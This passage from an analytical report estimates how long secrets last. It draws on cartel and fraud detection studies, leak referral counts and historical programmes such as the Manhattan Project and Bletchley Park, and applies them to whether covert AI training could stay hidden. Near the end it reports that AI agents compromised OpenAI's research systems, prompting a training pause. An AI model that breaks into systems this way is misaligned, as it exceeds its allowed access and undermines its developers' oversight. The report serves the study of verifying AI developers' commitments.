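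At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If people who are going to speak do so at a constant rate, about 12% of them would make their first report within six weeks and 42% within six months. Half of those reports would stay inside the organisation. A company that cheated during a six-week pause might therefore finish before most of the employees willing to expose it had told anyone. The calculation could underestimate early reports, because some people may be so shocked that they speak within days.

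### Why thirty leaks don't give a leak rate

The 30 cases give the number of leaks but not the person-years needed to calculate a leak rate. If each whistleblower had ten colleagues who also knew but stayed silent, and each secret lasted three years, there would be 30 leaks in 990 person-years, or a leak rate of 3% a year. With a thousand silent colleagues in each case, the rate would be 0.03% a year. Most of the organisations had over 10,000 employees, but their size is weak evidence of how many employees knew.

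Either figure would still be too high for secrets in general, because the sample has the same selection bias as Grimes's three cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it contains only whistleblowers who succeeded, so it leaves out people who kept quiet and people who spoke to no effect.

The same gap makes it hard to say what causes people to speak. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a fraud and 870 of them think it is wrong. If ten employees chosen at random speak, about nine will have moral objections, even though the objections made nobody more likely to speak. To learn whether moral objections matter, we need to know how common they are among those who stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about the whistleblowers' colleagues and used it when judging motives, but it was too sparse to publish.

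A better study would start with people who know about wrongdoing, record their circumstances and attitudes, then wait to see who reveals it. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a 2023 review of research methods, Fischer and Gollwitzer say they know of no study that measured people before it was clear which of them would become whistleblowers.

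## Detection rates for cartels, corporate fraud and classified information

Economists who study price-fixing have hundreds of exposed cases, rather than three or thirty, and have spent decades trying to estimate how many cartels go undetected.

### What the lifetimes of caught cartels reveal

In a price-fixing cartel, competing firms secretly agree what to charge. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated the yearly chance that American authorities would catch one, using only the lifetimes of cartels already caught. The paper assumed that cartels form at random and end at a constant hazard. Lifetimes then follow the same exponential curve as in the simplest leak model, and the hazard is one divided by the average lifetime. If cartels last six or seven years on average, about 15% end each year.

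One estimate, based on 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988, puts a cartel's chance of getting caught at no more than 13% to 17% a year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used the same method on 86 convictions by the European Commission and got about 13%. A later team got 24% for more than 200 cartels in developing countries. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026) applies the method to Peru, where officials want a figure for setting fines.

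Many people have read these numbers as the share of cartels that get caught, or as the yearly chance of detection. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us about the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that they are neither. A cartel can also end because its members fall out or the market changes. Let λ be the chance that it collapses by itself in a given year, and ρ the chance that the authorities discover it while it is active. It gets through the year with probability

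s = (1 − λ)(1 − ρ)

We can work out s from the lifetimes of caught cartels, but not how much of the danger comes from λ and how much from ρ. If s is 85% and the authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year, caught cartels would have the same lifetimes in all four rows of this table.

| Chance of discovery per year | Chance of collapse per year | Share of cartels never discovered |
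|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 33% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 93% |

The 15% figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of discovery, and it cannot be used to estimate how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei cite a brief to an American appeals court that used these studies to argue that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. They add that one of them also misread the 15% in an earlier paper.

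They also examined whether caught cartels are typical. If all cartels face the same risks of discovery and collapse, caught cartels are typical, because the authorities discover the same fraction of cartels at every age. If the risks vary, there are two opposing biases. Cartels that are easy to discover end early and are over-represented among those caught, which makes cartels in general look shorter-lived than they are. Cartels that are prone to collapse often end before anyone notices them, which makes cartels in general look longer-lived.

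Harrington and Wei estimated the net bias using 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985. The authorities caught nearly all of them before 1993, when they made leniency for confessing members much more generous. These cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. The two biases roughly cancelled, and Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending in a given year, with a range of about 14% to 20%.

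The same data contain a rare hint about frailty, the hidden differences between secrets. Harrington and Wei found that the lifetimes fitted best if cartels differed little in their risk of discovery. Their average estimate of the variation corresponds to a k of about 16 in the gamma frailty model. At that k, a secret with three expected exposing leaks has about a 6% chance of survival, close to the simple model's 5% and far below the 38% for k = 0.5. But Harrington and Wei had ruled out very large differences in advance, and cartels with almost no chance of discovery would rarely appear in the data.

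### Catching the same firms twice

Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011) uses a different method, capture-recapture, which comes from ecology. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she nets another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. If every fish is equally easy to catch, her first catch was about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so there are about 500. Ormosi counts a firm as marked when the European Commission first catches it in a cartel, and as recaptured when the Commission catches it again.

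Unlike the fish in this example, firms can leave the population between catches by closing down, giving up price-fixing or learning to hide it. Ormosi's model therefore has two probabilities: p is the chance that the Commission catches a firm in a given year (not a leak rate here), and φ is the chance that the firm can still be caught a year later. For a firm caught in year one, the chance that it escapes in year two and is caught again in year three is

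φ₁(1 − p)φ₂p

where φ₁ applies to the year after a capture and φ₂ to later years. He wrote down a similar expression for each firm's record and found the values that made all the records together most likely.

His data covered 110 cases and 492 firms from 1984 to 2005. The Commission caught 94 of those firms more than once. The estimated chance of catching a firm was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. A firm had a 29% chance of remaining catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in later years. Some firms presumably stopped fixing prices after they were caught and others became more careful, but the method can't distinguish the two groups.

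Ormosi considers his detection rates an upper limit, because firms that the Commission has never caught are probably harder to catch. This is plausible, but the rates understate the risk to firms that are actively colluding. A firm that stops colluding for a few years and then starts again counts as having escaped detection throughout, even though there was nothing to detect during the break.

The method also assumes that captures are independent, which they clearly aren't when one raid exposes half a dozen firms. Ormosi tested how far the records departed from this assumption, judged the departure tolerable, and widened his margins of error to allow for it. Dependence is a much milder problem here than in leak models, because linked captures mostly make the estimates look more precise than they are.

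*A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that the authorities discover less than a fifth of colluding firms. The method estimates a rate per year, so the share eventually discovered can be higher. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasted six years would have a 62% chance of discovery.

### Twenty insiders or thirty thousand

These studies count cartels and firms, not people, so estimating a leak rate per person requires guessing the number of insiders. Ormosi's cases involved about six firms each. If three or four managers at each firm knew, a cartel had about 20 insiders. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year and every discovery starts with an insider, the leak rate is about 0.5% per insider per year, more than 1,000 times Grimes's value of 4.09 in a million. If the chance of discovery is only 1% a year, the leak rate is still over 100 times his.

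Grimes's equation gives a group of 20 a 0.008% chance of exposure per year, which looks far too low for a cartel. Some cartels are discovered because customers complain or investigators notice odd prices, and leniency gives cartel members an unusual reason to talk. But even if only one discovery in a hundred came from an insider, a 10% annual chance of discovery would imply a leak rate about 12 times Grimes's.

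On Grimes's figures, PRISM had a hazard of exposure of about 0.12 a year with 30,000 insiders. Cartels may face a similar hazard with about 20 insiders. This could mean the number of insiders matters much less than exp(−pNt) implies, but both estimates come from secrets that came out, and any secret that comes out after about six years will appear to have a hazard of roughly this size, however many people knew.

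### Frauds that surfaced when an auditor collapsed

To learn what share of secrets stay hidden, researchers need an event that exposes some of the hidden ones. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 was such an event. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had audited Enron, the energy company whose enormous fraud came to light in 2001. After the collapse, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Regulators, investors and reporters also began looking much more closely at these clients, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

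Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this scrutiny as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that treats otherwise similar companies differently. Suppose that a share f of companies are committing fraud, and that outsiders normally detect a share d of these frauds. In an ordinary group of companies, the share with a detected fraud is f × d. Among Andersen's former clients it is f × D, where D is the detection rate under extra scrutiny. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

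d/D = (f × d)/(f × D)

The researchers found about three times as much detected fraud among Andersen's former clients, which were under extra scrutiny, so the normal detection rate is about a third of the rate under that scrutiny. If the scrutiny caught every fraud, about two-thirds of frauds normally go undetected by outsiders. If it missed some, the share is higher.

The main assumption is that f was the same in both groups. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the same threefold difference would mean that outsiders normally detect up to two-thirds of frauds. Andersen's role at Enron is a reason to worry about this, though its other clients weren't necessarily dishonest.

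A 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that a quarter of corporate fraud was detected in normal times and that one in seven large American public companies was engaged in fraud. The latest version raises the share detected to a third and lowers the proportion of companies engaged in fraud to one in ten.

This estimate can't be made from cartel lifetimes, and it gives some idea of how much selection bias might affect estimated leak rates. If there were two hidden conspiracies for each exposed one, with the same number of insiders and the same age, the pooled estimate from Grimes's three cases would fall from 8.6 to 2.9 in a million. Nobody knows whether large government secrets stay hidden as often as corporate frauds.

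In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the groups one might expect to find fraud. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to gain money. A chance to improve their reputation made little difference, except for journalists covering large cases.

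The finding about access supports counting insiders rather than all employees. But several of the groups that exposed these frauds were outside the company, so anyone who considers only disclosures by employees may substantially underestimate the chance of exposure.

### Do more conspirators get caught sooner?

All the models above assume that a secret becomes less safe as more people share it, but there is little direct evidence for this. Harrington and Wei suggest that cartels with more firms may be easier to discover because more people could let something slip. They give this as a reason for one of their assumptions and did not test it.

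The closest thing to a test comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The table shows how long frauds lasted by the number of perpetrators and, separately, by the perpetrator's rank.

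| Who committed the fraud | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 months | $55,000 |
| Two people | 12 months | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | 12 months | $324,000 |
| Ordinary employee | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 |

Frauds by three people last just as long as frauds by one. If the only danger were that a perpetrator might talk, and each was equally likely to, they should last a third as long. The perpetrator's rank affects duration much more than the number of perpetrators does, perhaps because executives can override checks and intimidate the people who notice.

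This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Only about 1% of the frauds came to light through a confession, so tripling the number of people who might confess would hardly change the total risk of exposure. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all frauds. Leak models depend on how many colleagues knew, but the survey counts only perpetrators. More colleagues may know about a lone embezzler's fraud in a busy office than about one planned by three executives who meet in private.

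The way ACFE collects its cases could also hide an effect. It asks each examiner to describe the largest fraud they recently investigated. Longer frauds cost more, so the sample probably contains too many of them, and it contains no unsolved frauds. Two opposing effects may also cancel each other. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily, which would lengthen a fraud, but involving more people could also shorten it.

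The simplest model, a constant hazard, describes most of the spread in fraud durations well. Under an exponential curve with a median of 12 months, 29% of frauds would end within six months, 75% within two years and 97% within five. The actual figures are 33%, 78% and 95%. There are slightly more very short and very long frauds than the model predicts, which would be expected if some frauds were more prone to leaks than others.

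Employers that had a hotline or some other formal way to report fraud typically detected it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. This may be partly because employers that set up hotlines are also more careful in other ways.

Detection here usually means that the employer found out. Somebody then alerted law enforcement in 27% of cases and the media in only 1%. Among employers that didn't refer a case to the authorities, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. When the employer itself is keeping the secret, as in covert training, an employee's report to management would achieve nothing, so these durations probably understate how long such a secret would last.

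### Leaks per clearance holder

Official counts give a crude leak rate for classified information. An American agency that believes somebody has leaked such information can refer the matter to the Justice Department as a possible crime. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, reported in *Leaks of Classified Info Surge Under Trump* (2019) that agencies made 120 referrals in 2017 and 88 in 2018, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016.

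About four million people held security clearances in 2017 and 2018, and between four and five million in most of the earlier years. Dividing referrals by the number of clearance holders gives rates that can be compared with those from Grimes's cases.

| Source of the estimate | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|
| Grimes's value, from PRISM | 4.09 |
| Grimes's three cases pooled | 8.6 |
| Leak referrals, 2009–2016 | about 8 to 10 |
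| Leak referrals, 2017–2018 | about 26 |
| FBI laboratory | 245 |

The referral rates are two to six times Grimes's value, but this rough agreement doesn't confirm it, because the rates measure different things. Grimes's p is the chance that an insider exposes one particular secret, while a referral may concern any of the secrets a clearance holder knows. If the typical holder knew 100 secrets worth leaking and was equally likely to leak any of them, the rate per secret in 2017 and 2018 would be about 0.26 in a million, well below Grimes's value.

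Other errors make the referral rate too low. Agencies can refer only the leaks they notice, and they don't refer all of those. A spy who passes documents to a foreign government may go unnoticed for years, and senior officials often brief reporters with their superiors' approval. Many clearance holders see little or no classified material, so dividing by all of them understates the rate among those who do.

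The classification appendix includes a guess that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 cleared Americans leak, counting all leaks. If that is a yearly rate, agencies referred only about 3% to 26% of leakers in 2017 and 2018.

The jump in referrals is harder to reconcile with a leak model than their average level is. The number of clearance holders didn't rise in 2017, but referrals ran at more than two and a half times their earlier average. If leaks became that much more common, the change of president affected many insiders at once, which violates the assumption that they act independently. Alternatively, the new administration may have been more inclined to report leaks. The right explanation can't be determined from the totals alone, so even this simple count doesn't give a stable value for p.

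### Is the half-life of secrets falling?

In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), the law professor Peter Swire argued that intelligence agencies can no longer expect to keep secrets for decades. He had served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's disclosures. One reason he gave is that an insider can now copy a huge number of documents onto a small drive, and anyone can publish them worldwide. Another is that agencies depend on computer specialists, many of whom distrust government secrecy and consider Snowden a whistleblower rather than a traitor. Swire advised officials to consider how an operation would look on the front page of a newspaper before they approve it.

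In the simplest model, a secret's half-life can fall because more people know it or because each person's chance of exposing it, p, rises. Easy copying shortens the half-life mostly by raising p. It may not make anyone more willing to talk, but it lets those who do talk bring proof, as Snowden did. Better monitoring of employees lowers p, since an agency that records every download is more likely to catch someone copying files before they leave the building.

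Swire argues from causes and examples rather than measured lifetimes of secrets, and later figures only partly support him. The rise in leak referrals fits his prediction but covers just two years. In ACFE's surveys, the median duration of a fraud fell from 18 months in 2016 to 16 in 2018, 14 in 2020 and 12 in 2022, then stayed at 12 in 2024 and 2026. Ormosi estimates that the yearly chance of detecting a European cartel peaked in 1993 and 1998 but did not rise steadily over the period up to 2005.

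These trends also have a selection problem. Each survey of caught frauds leaves out those still running, so a fraud that began in 2020 and comes to light in 2035 will not lengthen the average until 2035. To show that secrets in general are coming out sooner, researchers would need to follow all the secrets that began in a given year, including those nobody has yet discovered.

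## Secrets that thousands of people kept or lost

Historians have reconstructed a few very large secrets in enough detail to roughly test the formula exp(−pNt), although nobody has followed a whole set of secrets from their first day. Four government programmes can serve as test cases: the American project to build the atomic bomb, British codebreaking at Bletchley Park, the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, and Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

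### Half a million workers on the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, but that count leaves out everyone who had already quit. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left every month. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

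A leak model should use the larger number, because people who leave a job still remember what they saw there. If the 485,000 people joined at a steady pace over three years, then by the end they had known what they knew for a year and a half on average. That makes about 730,000 person-years of knowing, roughly three times the person-years of work the project paid for.

Hardly any of these people knew the secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let workers know only what their jobs required. The physicist Henry Smyth, who headed two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. According to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, practically none of the thousands of employees at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, really knew what they were producing. The women who operated one of the plants watched meters and turned dials.

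In August 1945, Life magazine guessed that a few dozen people had known the full meaning of the project and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. That guess may be too low. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, had over 2,500 people by the end of the war, although most of the town's residents didn't know the laboratory's final goal.

According to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 on. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. These cases amount to a little under one per hundred workers per year, well over a thousand times Grimes's rate of 4.09 in a million. Yet the public did not learn from any of these leaks that America was building an atomic bomb.

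This case lets us separate how often insiders talk from how often their talk exposes the secret, which Grimes's three cases did not. If 1,500 leaks led to no public exposure, the chance that a given leak would expose the secret was probably below 0.2%. The figure applies only to a closely policed workforce, since officers tried to trace every leak to its source and usually reprimanded the culprit. They also chased some false alarms. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and the officers traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

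The most alarming newspaper story appeared in March 1944, when John Raper, a Cleveland Press columnist on holiday, described a guarded "forbidden city" at Los Alamos. He named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of huge explosions, along with rumours of poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that the head of security at Los Alamos thought Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in Who's Who. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but Raper turned out to be in his sixties.

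Censors stopped Time magazine from following up the story, and Germany and Japan don't seem to have done anything with it. Wellerstein attributes the project's secrecy partly to luck. The false rumours may also have helped, since a reader in Berlin couldn't tell which part of the article was true.

Some insiders objected to the bomb but kept their protests inside the government. Raw Story's *The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster* describes an engineer who warned President Truman about the bomb by letter, and dozens of scientists signed a petition to Truman in July 1945. A leak model that counted everyone with a moral objection as a likely leaker would have wrongly predicted a newspaper story.

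### What the Soviets knew

The Soviet Union learned of Allied plans for an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project existed. An informant in the British civil service told Moscow within days of Britain's decision in 1941 to start research on a bomb, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. In April 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission. He had inferred from their absence, without an insider's help, that the research had become secret.

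Historians have since identified at least seven people in the American, British and Canadian work who spied for the Soviets. Four of them were at Los Alamos: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. Los Alamos had about 2% of the project's workers. If every worker had been equally likely to leak the secret, the chance that four or more of the seven spies worked there would have been less than one in 100,000. The Soviets targeted the places that mattered most, which is one more reason why the total number of workers is a poor guide to the risk of a leak.

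Two of the seven were Soviet agents before they joined the project. Fuchs was already spying in England when he was chosen for the British team that went to America. George Koval had trained as a Soviet military intelligence agent before the American army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, as the Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) describes. Under the formula exp(−pNt), a leak becomes likely only as person-years accumulate, but a recruit who is already a spy can leak the secret on the first day.

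The spies also did not act independently. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that many had help from relatives. Fuchs's sister helped him meet his courier, and Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him.

The Americans didn't know how much spies had learned about the atomic bomb. An official history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial information (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Groves's officers tapped phones and opened mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed no interest, and Truman thought he hadn't understood.

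American codebreakers began reading the relevant Soviet telegrams only in 1946, and the police arrested Fuchs in 1950. Hall's part became public in 1995. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the revelation of Seborer's role to 2019, more than seventy years after the war.

### Thirty years of silence about Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park, a country estate north of London, the British read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park* puts the staff at nearly 10,000 in 1945. Three-quarters were women and few were older than 24, so most were still alive when the secret became public in the 1970s.

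In July 1945, the British committee that oversaw intelligence ruled that the public must never learn that the Allies had been reading German messages, but officials thought it would be almost impossible to keep the secret for even a few years (Aldrich, 2004, *Policing the Past*). They worried less about talkative clerks than about historians, who might guess the secret by comparing German orders with the speed of the Allied response.

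The government therefore told its official historians about Ultra and ordered them to leave it out of their books. It also vetted the memoirs of ministers and generals. When Churchill wanted to print his wartime telegrams, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service took him to dinner and persuaded him to paraphrase them. Leak models don't include this work, but without it documents might have revealed the secret even if all the staff had kept quiet.

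The people who leaked these secrets were usually too important to punish. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a thinly disguised novel about a wartime trick in which British intelligence planted false plans on a corpse, and nobody prosecuted him. Ewen Montagu, who had run the operation, was furious, and used Cooper's book to win permission to publish his own in 1953. In this case, the first leaker's rank mattered more than the number of people who knew.

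Ultra became famous in 1974 with *The Ultra Secret*, a book by a former air force intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, which the government had reluctantly allowed to be published. A French officer, Gustave Bertrand, had told much of the story a year earlier, but in French, and few people in Britain or America noticed, according to Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*. Even after Winterbotham's book, a minister told Parliament that wartime intelligence staff were still bound by the Official Secrets Act, according to Hansard (1974), the parliamentary record.

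As with the bomb, the Soviet Union learned the secret before the public did. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley during the war, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow some thirty years before the British public heard of them.

Bletchley's staff also had little reason to expose their work, because they had helped to win a popular war and their silence hid no crime. The doctors and officials who knew about Tuskegee had wrongdoing to confess, and so would employees of a company that was breaking a public promise. Bletchley is therefore good evidence that thousands of people can keep a secret they are proud of, but weaker evidence that they can keep one that some of them think is wrong.

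### Biopreparat and Natanz

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s as a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000. Many employees worked on real medicines or had heard only a cover story, and there is no reliable count of those who knew about the weapons.

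The wider Soviet programme survived a deadly accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk run by the military, not Biopreparat, and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

Biopreparat lost its secret in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership the next year but did not tell the public. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

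Iran kept its Natanz plant secret for a much shorter time. It began building the plant, much of it underground, around 2000. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that a secret nuclear site was under construction there. A few months later, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used commercial satellite pictures to argue that it was an enrichment plant. International inspectors visited in February 2003. Iran maintained that it had not yet been required to declare the plant because it had not brought in any nuclear material.

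It is still unclear how the opposition group learned about Natanz. The group claimed to have sources inside Iran, but some journalists and officials suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave it the information. If they are right, at least one government knew about Natanz before the public did, and the exposure may not have started with an insider. Intelligence agencies today would also have ways besides insiders to look for a hidden AI project.

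The table compares the four programmes. Where no good count exists, it gives an assumed number so that the formula can be applied.

| Programme | People employed | People who knew the purpose | Kept from a rival government | Kept from the public | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 485,000 in total | About 1,000 | Soviet Union: never; Germany and Japan: 3 years | 3 years | Official announcement |
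| Bletchley Park | About 10,000 at the end | Unknown; 1,000 assumed | Soviet Union: about 3 years; Germany: the whole war | About 35 years | A former officer's book |
| Biopreparat | Over 30,000 at its peak | Unknown; a tenth assumed | About 15 years | Almost 20 years | Official admission after a defection |
| Natanz | Unknown; 1,000 assumed | Unknown; 100 assumed | 2 years or less | About 2 years | An opposition group |

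### Predicted and actual exposures

The next table gives the number of exposing leaks the simple model predicts, which is p multiplied by person-years. It uses Grimes's lowest leak rate, from PRISM, and his highest, from the FBI laboratory. The count for Bletchley runs to 1974 and ignores deaths. The count for Biopreparat runs to 1989 and assumes the average staff was half the peak.

| Who counts as an insider | Person-years | Predicted at 4.09 in a million | Predicted at 245 in a million |
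|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, everyone | 730,000 | 3.0 | 179 |
| Manhattan Project, those who knew | 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Bletchley Park, everyone | 300,000 | 1.2 | 74 |
| Bletchley Park, those who knew | 30,000 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Biopreparat, everyone | 225,000 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Biopreparat, those who knew | 22,500 | 0.09 | 6 |
| Natanz, everyone | 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Natanz, those who knew | 200 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

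No insider exposed the Manhattan Project to the public before the official announcement. If all 485,000 workers were insiders, the secret had only a 5% chance of lasting that long at Grimes's lowest leak rate, and almost no chance at his highest. If only a thousand were insiders, the chances were 99% at the lowest rate and 48% at the highest. The smaller count fits much better, as one would expect, since a worker who turned dials at Oak Ridge knew too little to expose the project.

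The better fit is partly misleading, though, because Grimes's lowest rate is per employee rather than per person who knew the secret. If only 1% of the NSA's staff knew about PRISM, the rate per insider would be 409 in a million. At that rate, the model would predict 1.2 public exposures for the thousand people who understood the Manhattan Project, and 12 for Bletchley by 1974. Either Bletchley's staff were far more discreet than that, or far fewer than a thousand of them knew enough to expose Ultra.

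The model predicts too few leaks from the same project to the Soviet Union, even though the leak rate to the American press was too low to measure. Seven spies among roughly a thousand people over three years is a rate of about 2,300 per million people per year, more than nine times the FBI value. Some of the seven probably weren't among the thousand people Life referred to, but even with 5,000 insiders the rate would be nearly twice the FBI value.

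Biopreparat had one decisive defection in about fifteen years, which is close to what the lowest rate predicts for the whole staff. It also fits a rate of 44 in a million among the tenth of the staff assumed to have known the secret. This agreement is very weak evidence because it rests on a single event and a guessed headcount.

Natanz was exposed much sooner than the model predicts. Even if a thousand people knew and leaked at the FBI laboratory's rate, the chance of exposure within two years was only 39%. At the lowest rate it was below 1%. Outsiders may have noticed the enormous building site and the purchases that went with it, which is a simpler explanation than bad luck or unusually talkative staff. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which may have been the main danger in this case.

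### War, belief and fear

FAS reports that, according to the Manhattan Project's own history, people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting, rather than fear of punishment. The war also made newspapers willing to follow a voluntary censorship code. Both influences were temporary, so a leak rate measured during the war would have been a poor forecast for 1946. Groves expected tens of thousands of former employees to start talking once the fighting stopped, which was one reason he favoured publishing an official account within days of Hiroshima.

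*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that ideology was by far the strongest motive for the atomic spies, and suggests that money mattered less because spying could lead to decades in prison or to execution. Hall, a communist, approached the Soviets himself at 19. He told them that their country should not have to face an American monopoly on such a weapon. He did not see the war as a reason to keep quiet, since the Soviet Union was an ally.

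Harsh punishment may also make leaks rarer but more damaging. A Soviet scientist who wanted to expose Biopreparat had no free newspaper to call and could expect severe punishment, which must have kept the leak rate low. But anyone determined to speak had good reason to flee abroad first, and Pasechnik took years of inside knowledge straight to a foreign government.

### True reports that people doubted

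Spies gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material on the bomb, but Soviet scientists still checked it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the checking took so much effort that the spying may not have saved any time. Another historian, David Holloway, estimates that without the spying the Soviets would have tested their first bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. He also thinks they would have gained more if their leaders had paid more attention to the spies' reports during the war.

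The Soviets had reason to be careful with the leaked material. It might have been American disinformation, and the project's leaders feared execution if the first test failed. Two separate spies gave them the design of the plutonium bomb. A second leak is irrelevant in the simple model, but this one helped the Soviets trust the design enough to copy it.

Outsiders with less at stake may not check whether a leak is true. Ultra had leaked several times by 1973 but was still secret. Deutsch recalls that French and German publications had occasionally claimed before then that the Allies broke Enigma, but historians ignored these claims because they usually appeared alongside other sensational stories of doubtful authenticity.

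### Remembered for lasting

Historians write about Bletchley partly because its secret lasted so long, so its lifetime is a poor guide to that of other secrets. Suppose twenty secrets are equally well kept, each with the same constant hazard of exposure. On average, the longest-lived will last 3.6 times the mean lifetime, and the first to come out will last only a twentieth of the mean. Someone who remembers only the longest-lived secret will overestimate how discreet large groups are, and remembering only the shortest-lived leads to the opposite mistake.

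These four programmes also have the same selection bias as Grimes's cases, because all of them have become public. The comparison leaves out the many minor secrets that leaked within weeks and that nobody wrote books about.

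## How many people would know about covert AI training

As with the Manhattan Project, many more people would work near covert AI training than could expose it. No AI developer publishes how many people could expose it, so any estimate has to be a guess based on staff sizes.

Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* counted 300 there and 770 at OpenAI a few years earlier. Most employees never work on a training run, so a model's author list is a better guide to how many people would know about one. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people, while the December 2024 report on V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 200. Google presumably credits many people who built tests or products around the models and might not know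 when the main run took place. Even DeepSeek's shorter list includes data annotators and business staff.

### Seeing the run and understanding it

Researchers choose the data and check whether the model is learning. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a record of job advertisements, lists vacancies for engineers in power management and in collective communication, the software chips use to exchange results during training. People in those jobs would probably recognise a large run even if their managers called it something else. Security staff guard the finished model, and finance staff see what it cost.

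Outside firms also see some of the activity. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Amazon, SpaceX, and Google with Broadcom as Anthropic's suppliers of computing power. Their technicians can tell that the machines are busy, but they learn little from that about whether a customer is keeping a promise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models intended for release, following the discovery on July 20 that AI agents had compromised its research systems. On August 7 OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models for this kind of work fell by 59%, but researchers gave 17% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Anyone who could see only how busy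 the chips were would hardly have noticed the change.

Even an engineer who saw Astra training during the first weeks might not have known whether it broke the pause, because most of the computing power used for training in those weeks went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures.

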